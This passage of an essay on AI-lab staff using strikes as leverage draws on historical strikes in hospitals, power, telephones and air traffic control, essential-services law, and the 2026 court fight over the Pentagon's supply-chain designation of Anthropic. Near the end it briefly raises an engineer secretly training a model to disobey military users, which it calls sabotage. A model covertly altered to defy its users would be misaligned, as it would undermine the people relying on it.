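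### May clinicians strike for patient safety?

Clinicians who strike for safer staffing can argue that they have a duty to future patients as well as current ones. If a ward has too few nurses, patients come to harm even when nobody is on strike, and a nurse who keeps working without protest does nothing to change that. Striking may therefore do patients more good than harm if milder protests have failed, the strike has a real chance of improving care, and emergency cover keeps the immediate danger low. *A deliberative framework to assess the justifiability of strike action in healthcare* accordingly begins with the evidence on how much harm strikes do.

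The purpose of the strike mattered to some of the eight health workers Essex and Smithard interviewed, six of whom had not gone on strike. One resident doctor had joined the 2015 and 2016 strikes because the proposed contract seemed unsafe, but would not join the later ones, which seemed to be "only about pay". This doctor arranged to be on leave or doing research on strike days, to support colleagues without withholding care. Another participant said that pay affected whether staff stayed, and saw a strike as a way to signal discontent with how the government ran the health service.

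I think the objection that most needs an answer is that the patients who suffer in a strike are not the ones who benefit.

When a strike postpones a woman's cancer test, she gains nothing from a staffing rule that takes effect next year, and nobody asked whether she was willing to wait for the sake of later patients. Hospitals also make some patients wait for others, such as when they cancel a hip operation to free a bed for an emergency, but they do this to limit harm. Strikers cause disruption to win a concession, and they would often benefit from it themselves.

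Emergency cover answers part of this objection. Most people would accept that a nurse may delay someone's hip operation by two weeks, but not that she may leave an intensive care patient unattended. The case for striking is therefore strongest when the harm is small and reversible and the benefit to patients is likely. Strikers will usually find the benefit harder to demonstrate. Gruber and Kleiner cite research that found fewer heart attack deaths in hospitals with nurses' unions, but that research does not show that strikes were the reason.

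Some interviewees also said that hospitals and the government share responsibility for patients' safety. That is true, and a government that refuses to negotiate deserves some of the blame for a long strike. But strikers are still responsible for the cover they choose to provide.

### Strikes that won safer staffing

In January 2023, about 7,000 nurses at two New York hospital groups, Mount Sinai and Montefiore, went on strike for three days, mainly over staffing. Both employers had already offered pay rises of about 19% over three years. The nurses returned to work with agreements that set nurse-to-patient ratios and included financial penalties if the hospitals didn't meet them. The penalties matter because a hospital can easily promise to hire more people without doing it.

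Nurses at St. Vincent Hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, also won better staffing, but their strike lasted ten months, from March 2021 to January 2022. The two sides had largely agreed on staffing by August. The strike continued because the hospital had hired permanent replacements and would not promise all the strikers their old jobs back.

Staffing is a promising demand because it protects patients and is also a working condition, so American employers have to negotiate over it. Safety staff at an AI lab could similarly ask, for example, for a minimum number of people watching a live model for misuse. But unions don't always hold out for staffing. The nurses on Long Island in 1999 wanted more staff and a 3% raise, and the reported settlement was a 2.5% raise.

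### How emergency cover reduces the pressure

Hospitals in England have become better at working through strikes. About a million appointments were cancelled in the disputes up to January 2024, according to *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments*. For the July 2025 strike, NHS England told hospitals to keep routine work going as well as emergency care. They maintained 93% of planned care in that strike and 95% in the November strike, even though slightly more doctors were absent each day in November, according to NHS England's *NHS maintained almost all care for patients during doctors strike* (2025).

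The BMA objected that senior doctors should be covering emergencies, not routine operations. In its *Resident doctors guide to industrial action in England* (2025), it called the new policy irresponsible. The union's safety concern was reasonable, since a consultant in an operating theatre can't also be in the emergency department. It also had an interest in the outcome, because a strike that patients barely notice puts little pressure on ministers.

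Covering for strikers can still be expensive. The government puts the cost of each strike day at about £50 million, or more than £1 billion for the 21 days between July 2025 and April 2026. It justified the settlement partly by saying it cost a fraction of what further strikes would. The residents kept some leverage even when nearly all planned care went ahead, because the health service had to pay for the cover. An employer that could arrange cover cheaply, for instance by having software do the work, would have less reason to settle.

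A union can increase the pressure by exempting fewer services from a strike. In February 2023 the Royal College of Nursing announced a 48-hour strike that would include emergency departments, intensive care and cancer care for the first time. Within a week the government agreed to talks and the union called off the strike. Ministers were also facing several other health strikes, so the threat to intensive care may not have been decisive. But it was probably the nurses' most powerful threat of the dispute, and it would also have been the hardest to justify carrying out, because the exemptions they proposed to drop had made their earlier strikes defensible.

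## What do strikes in power, telephones and air traffic control show?

People can depend on a service without depending on the staff who normally run it. A hospital needs other clinicians to cover for striking ones, but a telephone exchange connects most calls by itself, and a manager who used to repair lines can often do so again for a few weeks. The table compares four disputes in services that the public badly needed. The Northern Ireland dispute was the only one in which the authorities had nobody else who could do the work.

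| Dispute | Who stopped work | Length | What failed first | Who stood in | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Northern Ireland, 1974 | Power-station workers, then much of the workforce | 14 days | Power supply, on the first day | Nobody, in the power stations | The government fell |
| Telephones, AT&T, 1983 | 675,000 employees | Three weeks | Operator calls, repairs and installation | Managers | Compromise on pay and retraining |
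| Electricity, Con Edison, New York, 2012 | More than 8,000 employees, whom the company locked out | 26 days | Meter reading, customer offices and construction | About 5,000 managers | The state governor brokered a deal |
| Air traffic control, United States, 1981 | About 13,000 controllers | Two days until the dismissals | Flight schedules | Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | The president dismissed more than 11,000 |

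### Power cuts in Northern Ireland, 1974

Northern Ireland's new government, the Executive, took office in January 1974. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant and wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power in it with nationalists, who were mostly Catholic. The Sunningdale Agreement of the month before had also proposed a Council of Ireland, which would give the Irish Republic some say in the region's affairs. On 14 May the elected Assembly rejected a motion against these arrangements by 44 votes to 28. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of loyalists (hard-line unionists), called a general strike for the next morning.

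*Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes the council as a very small, informal committee. About a dozen people came to its meeting on the Saturday before the strike. Harry Murray, a shipyard shop steward, had found its contacts in the oil industry by walking four miles along Belfast harbour until he met two men who would talk to him. One loyalist politician told the organisers they wouldn't last twelve hours, and on the first morning most people went to work.

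The council had supporters in the power stations, who by lunchtime had cut the electricity supply to 60% of normal. Factories without power sent their workers home, which Anderson calls a lock-out rather than a strike. By the sixth day electricity output had fallen to about a third of normal, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. An official review, the Northern Ireland Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), puts it at about 40%.

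The strikers had promised to spare homes, farms and hospitals. Ernest Baird, a loyalist politician, told the Assembly that the strikers would cut output from 725 megawatts to about 400, and that industry used less than a third of the total. By his figures, closing every factory would still have left demand at about 480 megawatts, more than the strikers would supply. The electricity service also had no way to cut off industry while supplying homes and farms, so customers took turns without power. Outside Belfast, the blackouts lasted longer than the periods with power. Towards the end, water and sewage pumping was in critical trouble for lack of standby generators.

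Petrol was easier to ration, and the strikers did so with permits. The Department of Commerce calls their list of essential users bizarre. They counted farmers as essential but made no provision for animal feed, and they supplied doctors but forgot hospital support staff. To exempt the right users, people who control the fuel for a whole region would have to know how everything else in it works, whereas a nurses' union already knows the wards it exempts from a strike.

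### Why the Army could not take over

If power station workers went on strike, the government planned to have soldiers do the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while technical staff and middle managers carried on working. But when people began to discuss the plan in public, middle managers in Belfast and at Ballylumford, the largest station, signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops came in. The heads of the electricity service advised that soldiers and senior managers could not run the system without them. The power lines were also easy to sabotage.

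Relying on staff still willing to work was risky too. About 40% of the workers at Coolkeeragh, a station near Derry, were turning up, most of them Catholics. According to Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, the commerce minister, John Hume, had been warned that Ballylumford would close completely if he let the Coolkeeragh staff work. In a speech to the Assembly the same day, 21 May, Hume (1974) said that only these two stations were running and that either half of the system could collapse at any moment.

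On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations and Belfast's oil refinery. They delivered fuel, but the refinery's workers left when they found the Army there, and workers at a nearby gas plant stopped producing for the public. The council told its supporters to stop helping with essential services and announced that Ballylumford would close at midnight. The next day the Executive's leader, Brian Faulkner, resigned because the British minister for Northern Ireland refused to meet the strikers. His unionist colleagues resigned with him, and the Executive collapsed. By then the power system was approaching a total blackout.

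The Army later estimated that training soldiers to run the power system would take at least two years, and might still not be enough. The power workers therefore had scarce skills as well as positional power. If soldiers could have learned the jobs in a week, the same position would have given the workers much less leverage.

The power workers were only one cause of the Executive's fall. Armed loyalist groups blocked roads and frightened people away from work, and Anderson describes massive intimidation in the first few days. Melaugh thinks the most important cause was deep alienation among Protestants, which gave the strike wide support, and calls the British response shambolic.

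### The same power station refuses, 1977

The loyalists' second attempt, in May 1977, gives some idea of how much the power workers had mattered. The organisers, led by the preacher and politician Ian Paisley, wanted tougher action against the Irish Republican Army and a return to majority rule, which meant unionist government. *‘We couldn't do a Prague’* (Aveyard, 2015) describes their strategy as the one that had succeeded in 1974.

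In 1977 the organisers had barely consulted the 450 workers at Ballylumford, the power station that produced two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity. *Paisley* (Moloney and Pollak, 1986) reports that the workers voted against joining the strike by nearly three to two. The organisers turned to threats, and police received more than 1,000 complaints of intimidation in the first three days, according to *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)* (Lynn and Melaugh). But many factories stayed open because they had power, and the organisers gave up in under two weeks. The power workers' support was therefore probably necessary for the 1974 strike to succeed, even if it was not sufficient.

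Other things had changed too. The government flew in 1,200 extra soldiers before the strike began, police cleared roadblocks promptly, and much of the unionist leadership opposed the strike. Phoenix reports in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*, which draws on state papers, that the military was ready to seize the power stations and that officials blamed the strike's failure largely on its lack of a single clear aim.

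Paisley made a last appeal to the workers at Ballylumford on 7 May. They told him he could have full power or no power at all. If they walked out, they would all do so together and because of the threats, and hospitals and old people's homes would lose their electricity too. Paisley backed down because the workers, by refusing to provide any emergency cover, had made the strike too harmful for its own leader to go through with.

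### Leverage serves any cause

The 1974 strike is an awkward precedent for using staff as a check on AI developers. A few hundred people in power stations helped bring down a government that had just won a vote in an elected assembly. Their leverage came from their jobs, so it would have worked just as well for any other cause. Employees who could stop an AI lab from releasing a dangerous model could also stop a safety measure. OpenAI's staff have already removed most of a board that was meant to supervise the company.

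The strikers had a democratic argument. In the British general election that February, opponents of power-sharing had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats, and the council wanted new elections to the Assembly. Voters might well have thrown the Executive out. But technical skill gives workers no special claim to decide who governs, and the council cut off electricity to the Executive's supporters along with everyone else, without waiting for a vote.

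One safeguard is that workers with leverage have to agree to use it, and the Ballylumford workers refused to use theirs for Paisley. Strikes are also better at stopping things than at creating them. Moloney and Pollak quote a statement by Vanguard, a loyalist party, just before the 1977 strike: "A strike can only bring something down". In 1974 the strikers wanted to end the Executive, so they only had to stop it from governing. In 1977 they wanted a new system of government, which British ministers would have had to set up and defend.

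Stopping something can still do great damage. After the 1974 strike, Northern Ireland's politicians did not share power again until 1999. Company executives can also use their leverage for any cause, but the danger that staff will do so is a good reason to judge each staff campaign by what it demands.

### The telephone strike at AT&T, 1983

AT&T ran most of America's telephone system in 1983 and was due to break up the following January. Ruben (1984), in *Economy improves; bargaining problems persist in 1983*, reports that AT&T's 675,000 employees mainly wanted protection from the job cuts that might follow. Three unions called them out on strike on 7 August. The strike was one of the largest in American history, yet most customers could make calls as usual.

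Callers dialled most numbers directly, and automatic switches connected the calls. Two days into the strike, The Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon* reported delays for people who needed an operator or directory enquiries, but said most other calls went through smoothly. AT&T put many of its about 250,000 managers on 12-hour shifts to fill in for the strikers.

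The company still needed people when something broke. A striker quoted in The Baytown Sun's *Real Test Of Strike's Effect Still To Come* predicted that "the longer we're gone, the more things are going to wear out". In the Star Tribune's *Unfamiliar chores become routine in Bell strike* (1983), a company spokesman said that the network was highly automated, but people had to find the fault when trees fell on lines, water got into cables or relays got dirty.

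In *Telecom Strikes*, a POTs and PANs blog post, someone who filled in for strikers in St. Louis describes thunderstorms arriving almost as soon as the strike began. The author's colleagues got better at repairs, but the backlog still grew every day. The author also answered an operator call about a heart attack. Three towns had separate emergency systems, and it took ten minutes to find a dispatcher who would send an ambulance. A regular operator would have known whom to call. Replacement nurses in the Long Island strike similarly knew the job but not the hospital.

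Hurricane Alicia struck the Houston area in the second week of the strike. The largest union offered to send members to make emergency repairs without pay. AT&T accepted at first, but then turned away anyone who wouldn't take wages. Accepting wages would have made them strikebreakers.

The two sides reached a national agreement after two weeks and took another week to settle local issues. The union's president said the agreement gave members greater job security as technology changed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New pact nearly completes the connection between AT&T and unions*. Employees won a 5.5% raise in the first year, smaller raises after that and a $31 million retraining fund, but no guarantee against layoffs.

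AT&T's coming break-up may help to explain why the strikers got a fairly good result even though most callers hardly noticed the strike. Some of the striking clerks had been preparing for the break-up, and managers who should have been overseeing it were answering calls. AT&T could keep its service running without the strikers, but it could not also get ready for the break-up in January. Similarly, an AI lab whose staff went on strike might keep its current model online but fall behind on the next one.

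### How automation moved the leverage

As automation spread, strikes by telephone operators could disrupt fewer calls. When 155,000 employees struck AT&T again in 1986, only about 10% of its 33 million daily long-distance calls needed an operator, according to The Harvard Crimson's *155,000 Strike AT&T, Slow Phone Service*. In *Work & Technology in Telephone*, published in Dissent, a telephone worker thought new technology was one reason staff had lost skills, jobs and union strength in the decade after an earlier defeat.

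Managers were useful replacements partly because many had come up through the ranks. During a 1989 strike at Pacific Bell in California, a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that many managers had done the strikers' jobs before (*Pacific Bell Strike Delays Telephone Services in OC*). Some directory enquiries took five minutes longer, but service was "still pretty good". A company whose managers have never done the work would find it harder to use them as replacements.

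Repair crews kept more of their leverage, because automation had made the people who connected calls easier to do without but had not removed the need for people to fix faults. After more than 86,000 workers went on strike at the telephone company Verizon in 2000, CNNMoney (2000) reported that directory enquiries would be almost normal within a day of the settlement, but that repairs and installations would take longer. The company expected to need several weeks to get everything back to normal.

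### The Con Edison lockout, 2012

In a lockout, an employer keeps its staff from working to make them settle. Con Edison, which supplies electricity to New York City, locked out more than 8,000 workers on 1 July 2012, when their union contract expired during a dispute over pensions and other terms. The union would not promise a week's notice of a strike, so the company chose to lock them out on a day it had prepared for rather than risk a sudden walkout in a heatwave.

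About 5,000 managers then ran the system for 26 days. They stopped reading meters, closed customer offices and postponed construction to concentrate on keeping the power on. Their task was easier than the one officials in Northern Ireland had faced, because Con Edison had sold most of its power stations years earlier and mainly had to keep cables and substations working.

On 26 July, with severe thunderstorms on the way, Governor Andrew Cuomo brought the two sides together and the employees went back to work. Managers who could look after a working grid might not have been able to repair a badly damaged one, and voters would have blamed Cuomo as well as the company for a long blackout. Under the deal, existing staff kept their pensions but new recruits got a less generous plan.

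### The air traffic controllers' strike, 1981

About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981 for higher pay and a 32-hour week. Federal law forbade them to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who had not. The controllers' skills were rare and took years to learn, which by itself seemed to give them a strong bargaining position.

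The government responded by reducing the service. It made airlines cut their peak-hour flights at the busiest airports, by about half at first, while supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had stayed at work handled the rest. Many passengers could postpone a trip or drive, and a smaller staff could guide fewer planes without the whole system failing. Electricity officials in 1974 could not reduce demand so easily.

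After the government won, training enough new controllers took years, and staffing did not fully recover for most of a decade. The union counted 481 near misses in the first year, but that figure comes from one side of the dispute and means little without a count for a normal year. Reagan accepted these consequences because a concession would have encouraged other federal unions to strike illegally too. This made V very large in the condition for giving way. Staff who are hard to replace can therefore still lose quickly if their employer can operate with reduced service and badly wants to avoid giving in.

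### Leverage grows with time, but the state can act first

In an automated service, the harm from a strike builds up as faults go unrepaired. Suppose a telephone network develops 1,000 faults a day and managers can fix 700. The backlog grows by 300 a day, so it reaches 3,000 after ten days and 6,000 after twenty. If each fault cuts off one customer, the total time that customers have spent without service after t days, in customer-days, is roughly

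300 × t² / 2

This comes to 15,000 customer-days after ten days and 60,000 after twenty, so doubling the length of the strike quadruples the harm. If the regular crews return after twenty days and can fix 1,200 faults a day, they will need another 30 days to clear the backlog, because new faults keep arriving.

Real faults are less evenly spaced. A storm can cause weeks' worth of damage in one night, which is why the forecast mattered so much at Con Edison. Replacement workers may improve with practice, as they did in St. Louis, or tire from 12-hour shifts.

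Strikers may not have long enough for this to help them. They lose wages from the first day, when an automated service still works almost normally. Reagan acted against the controllers within two days, and in 1977 the British government had its extra soldiers in place before the strike began. Customers also adapt. In 1974, businesses with their own generators avoided the worst of the power cuts.

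A strike can also leave workers with less leverage in the next one. After the 1974 strike, officials studied whether soldiers could fill every vital job in the power system. The Department of Commerce thought this impractical, but the government was much better prepared three years later.

Staff who don't want to wait for a system to run down can switch it off, roughly as the power workers did in 1974. During the AT&T strike, some people vandalised telephone equipment, although the unions denied responsibility. Cutting off a service that people need hurts them on the first day and gives the state its strongest reason to step in.

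## How do governments limit strikes in essential services, and could the limits reach AI?

Most laws that limit strikes apply to hospitals, railways or the government's own employees, and few would cover an AI company's staff today. The US government also has powers over companies, and in 2026 it used one against Anthropic, arguing that the company's influence over its own models was a risk to national security.

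### What counts as an essential service

The usual international standard comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards. The ILO accepts strike bans for public servants who exercise the authority of the state, such as court officials. It also accepts bans in essential services "in the strict sense of the term", meaning services whose interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of part or all of the population.

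A service can be very important without meeting this definition. The ILO committee that hears complaints about union rights counts hospitals, electricity, water, telephones, firefighting and air traffic control as essential. It does not count banks, ports, the oil industry, the post or most transport. It has also decided that computing staff who run the systems for collecting taxes may strike. Such a strike could cause a government serious problems, but it is unlikely to cause deaths in the short term.

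Lists of essential services can change, because a service can become essential if a strike lasts long enough or spreads far enough. Uncollected rubbish, for example, becomes a health risk after several weeks.

The committee thinks that even in an essential service, people whose work has little to do with safety, such as hospital gardeners, should keep the right to strike. Those who lose the right should get fast, impartial arbitration in exchange, with awards the employer must carry out. Otherwise an employer would have little reason to offer them anything.

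Employers' organisations have long objected to these standards. The labour lawyer Tonia Novitz answers the complaint that they leave strikes "almost unrestricted" by arguing that they are clear and proportionate. Employers also argued that the treaty behind the standards, the ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948, contains no right to strike because it never mentions strikes.

The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in May 2026, in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). It held that the convention lets unions organise their own "activities", and that these can include strikes. The judges voted 10 to 4, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). They did not decide how far the right extends or what conditions governments may attach to it, leaving the ILO to define essential services. The opinion is not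 binding, as Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) reports.

Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’*, consider the opinion important for workers across the globe. It does not directly help American AI staff, because the United States never joined the convention. Britain did join, but British judges have to follow an Act of Parliament where it conflicts with a treaty. Staff at Google DeepMind in London could therefore use the opinion to argue for a change in the law, but probably not to defend an unlawful strike in court.

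### The laws that limit strikes

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general law on strikes in essential services. Each has several narrower ones.

| Law | What it does | Does it cover an AI company's staff? |
|---|---|---|
| US notice rule for health care | Makes unions give ten days' notice of a strike at a hospital or other care provider | No, even if hospitals use the company's model |
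| US emergency injunction | Lets a court stop a strike for up to 80 days to protect national health or safety | Possibly |
| US ban on federal strikes | Forbids government employees to strike | No, even if the government is the customer |
| US Railway Labor Act | Makes railway and airline unions go through long mediation before a strike | Perhaps at xAI |
| British minimum-service law, 2023 | Let employers require named staff to work in six sectors | No, and Parliament has repealed it |
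| British offence of endangering life | Makes it a crime to break an employment contract maliciously, knowing that this will probably endanger life | Yes, in an extreme case |

Under the notice rule, a hospital's nurses would have to give ten days' notice before striking, but the engineers who run an AI model in its emergency department could strike without notice.

The emergency injunction, which dates from 1947, is the American legal measure most likely to affect a strike at an AI lab. The president first appoints a board to report on the dispute. The attorney general can then ask a federal court to stop the strike if it affects all or a substantial part of an industry and would "imperil the national health or safety". Staff go back to work for up to 80 days while negotiations continue, and vote on the employer's last offer towards the end of that period. If there is still no agreement,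 they can strike again.

In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction of this kind against half a million steelworkers, citing the needs of defence programmes such as missiles. A government could make a similar argument about a lab whose models the military uses. Since only a few companies build the most capable models, a court might well accept that one of them is a substantial part of the industry. Presidents seldom use the power. George W. Bush was the last to do so, in 2002, after employers locked out dockworkers on the West Coast. If a president used it against a strike at a lab, the 80-day delay would give the lab time to prepare, so staff could lose their best moment to strike even though they kept the right to do so.

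The strike ban that Reagan enforced against the air traffic controllers applies to federal employees, so it would cover AI researchers only if the government employed them directly.

Congress can also prevent or end a strike by passing a law. In late 2022 American railway workers were close to striking, largely because most of them had no paid sick leave. Members of four of the twelve unions had voted down a deal that raised pay by 24% over five years. Congress imposed the deal on all twelve within days, and the Senate rejected a separate proposal for seven days of sick leave. Railways aren't essential under the ILO's definition, and the workers got no arbitration on sick leave, their main concern. Congress could treat a strike by AI developers' staff the same way if it thought the economic damage would be bad enough, even if nobody's life was at risk.

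The Railway Labor Act might already apply to staff at xAI, because xAI is part of SpaceX. If it does, a union there could not strike over a new contract until federal mediators ended the talks, and they have no deadline for doing so.

Britain's minimum-service law covered health, fire services, education, transport, border security and nuclear decommissioning. Ministers could set a minimum level of service for each, and employers could then name the people who had to work during a strike. No employer used it. Employers evidently thought that the lost goodwill and further strikes would outweigh the benefit of forcing some staff to work. When the train company LNER was reportedly considering it in January 2024, the drivers' union announced five extra days of strikes, then cancelled them once the company decided against it. The Employment Rights Act 2025 repealed the law.

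The British offence of endangering life dates from 1875 and carries up to three months in prison, though prosecutors seem hardly ever to have used it. An engineer might face this charge if she walked out knowing that a hospital's model would fail that night and that patients would probably be hurt. The legal immunity for trade disputes wouldn't help her, because it protects against lawsuits but not prosecution. She could argue that she had not acted maliciously, but she would have a much better defence if her union had arranged emergency cover, because harm would then no longer be the probable result.

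A Canadian case shows why it matters who decides which staff are essential. In 2008 Saskatchewan passed a law that let public employers decide this if they could not agree with the union. Staff they named could not strike, had little chance to challenge the decision and had no access to arbitration as an alternative. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck the law down by five votes to two, holding that the constitution protects the right to strike as part of collective bargaining. An AI lab with the same power would be tempted to call its hardest-to-replace engineers essential, whatever they worked on. American courts have not found a similar right to strike in the US constitution, so staff there would have a weaker case against such a law.

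### Which AI services could qualify?

A consumer chatbot is not an essential service. Many people might notice if it went offline for a week, but most could do without it or switch to a rival. Some people ask chatbots about chest pains, and an outage could hurt a few of them, but they can still ring a doctor. The chatbot would become an essential service if a health service closed its telephone advice line and sent callers to it instead.

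Hospital care is essential, but many of the things a hospital buys are not. If a model that writes up doctors' notes stops working, the doctors can write the notes themselves. A model that sorts emergency patients would meet the ILO's definition only if the hospital no longer had enough nurses to do the sorting. If the hospital let those nurses go, the AI company's staff might not know that their right to strike had weakened. Even then, the definition would justify limits only on the engineers who keep the model running. It would not justify limits on researchers building the next version, just as it does not justify them for hospital gardeners.

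The same reasoning applies to electricity. If a model forecasts demand and the operators can go back to their old software, a strike by the model's engineers endangers nobody. If the model controls the grid directly and nobody can run the grid without it, it should qualify as an essential service. In cases between these two, the length of the strike matters. If operators could run the grid by hand for three days, a one-day strike would be safe but a two-week strike would not.

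Military use is harder to classify. Convention No. 87 lets each country decide what union rights its armed forces have, but this exception doesn't cover engineers at a private company. The ILO also warns governments not to define public servants too broadly, since this could deny a very large group of workers the right to strike. To restrict a strike by these engineers, a government would therefore have to show that a stoppage would endanger lives. It could probably do so for a model that helped to run air defences and had no substitute.

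The best evidence of how much the US government depends on one model comes from its dispute with Anthropic, whose main model is Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened after President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once and the Treasury removed it within a week, so Claude was clearly not essential to either. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to stop using Claude, so it probably relied on it more, but it still expected to manage without it.

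A strike at Anthropic would not have cut off the military's access to the company's model either. Lin found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A strike would disrupt the military's use of AI if the military needed the lab's engineers every day to keep the model working, or could not wait for the next version.

A hospital, power-grid or military model with no fallback could therefore qualify today, but a consumer chatbot could not.

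### Powers over the company

A government that needs an AI system can also pressure the company that makes it. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put orders for national defence ahead of their other work. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. According to Judge Lin, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that he might use the Act to make it supply Claude without the company's restrictions.

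He didn't carry out this threat, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic could have argued that the Act lets the government have its orders for a product filled first, but not demand a different product. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model on different terms. That reply would have been weaker if removing the safeguards had required Anthropic to retrain the model.

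The Act exempts employment contracts from the president's power to give some contracts priority. A president could order a lab to deliver a model, but could not use this power to order its engineers to build it. Staff would feel the effects indirectly, because a company facing penalties for late delivery would be in more of a hurry to settle with them or replace them.

Seizing the company would be harder still. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents that power and chosen the 80-day injunction instead. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

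### How the Pentagon shut out Anthropic

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to do the opposite and shut Anthropic out as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude.

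Hegseth announced on 27 February that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and formally designated the company on 3 March. He relied on two laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the company had to challenge them in different courts. The older law defines the risk as an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a sensitive system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers anyone, not only an adversary, who might "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use.

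The government argued that a military can't depend on a supplier that might stop its software from working. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports that Anthropic gave the court link this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backs the designation, said a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

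Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere with a model already in use, and that it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply stop buying Claude. The company argued that the designation was really punishment for publicly disagreeing with the administration.

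Judge Lin agreed with Anthropic on 27 August and set aside the designation under the older law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. It claimed only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this claim. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential a few days before he declared it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

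The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under the ruling, training a model to behave in a certain way counts as manipulating it. Anthropic's inability to change a deployed model did not reassure the judges, because the Pentagon will need new models and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the ruling, had already said at the hearing in May that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

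The two courts applied different laws, so their definitions of a supply chain risk did not conflict, but they disagreed about motive. The appeals court saw no retaliation. In its opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any Pentagon business, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term.

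Katsas was right that the next model matters, and Lin's finding doesn't resolve that concern because it was about deployed models. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss a subtle change. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so if that alone makes a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could designate any of them. Anthropic differed from the others because it had refused the Pentagon's demands. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the demands or risk the same treatment.

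On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Samuel Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

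### Could a government treat staff as a security risk?

The appeals ruling was about a company, but a company's staff train its models. If a developer's power to shape or withhold the next model is a security risk whatever the developer's motives, a government could argue that the staff's power to do so is a risk too. The Pentagon told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly change a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", and a group of engineers could do the same.

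A government that reasoned this way could put pressure on a lab without punishing any employee. It could ask the lab to guarantee that staff disputes would never interrupt its service, or to put only people with security clearances on military models. DeepMind's staff want the right to refuse work, and the government might object that a supplier whose engineers can decline military projects is unreliable. Anthropic feared that its designation would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A lab that expected to lose that much would have a strong reason to deny its staff the right to refuse work and to keep organisers away from government projects.

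So far this is only an inference. Neither court was ruling on a strike or a refusal by staff, and the appeals court relied on a contract term that the company had rejected. The 2018 law also fits strikers poorly, because it concerns people who manipulate a system, and engineers who stop work leave the system as it was. It would fit an engineer who secretly trained a model to disobey military users much better, but that is sabotage, not collective action. The ruling also may not survive a rehearing.

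A designation also works poorly against staff who object to military work. It can't make anyone do that work, and it ends the company's sales to the military, which those staff may have wanted.

The government could use such a designation only where it had another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. If he had had none, he would have needed to keep the work going, and the 80-day injunction would have been the obvious way to do that during a strike. The appeals court might have been sympathetic. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it was reluctant to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judges who see the technology that way could quite easily find that a strike at a lab threatens national safety.

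## How does staff leverage change when people depend on the AI system?

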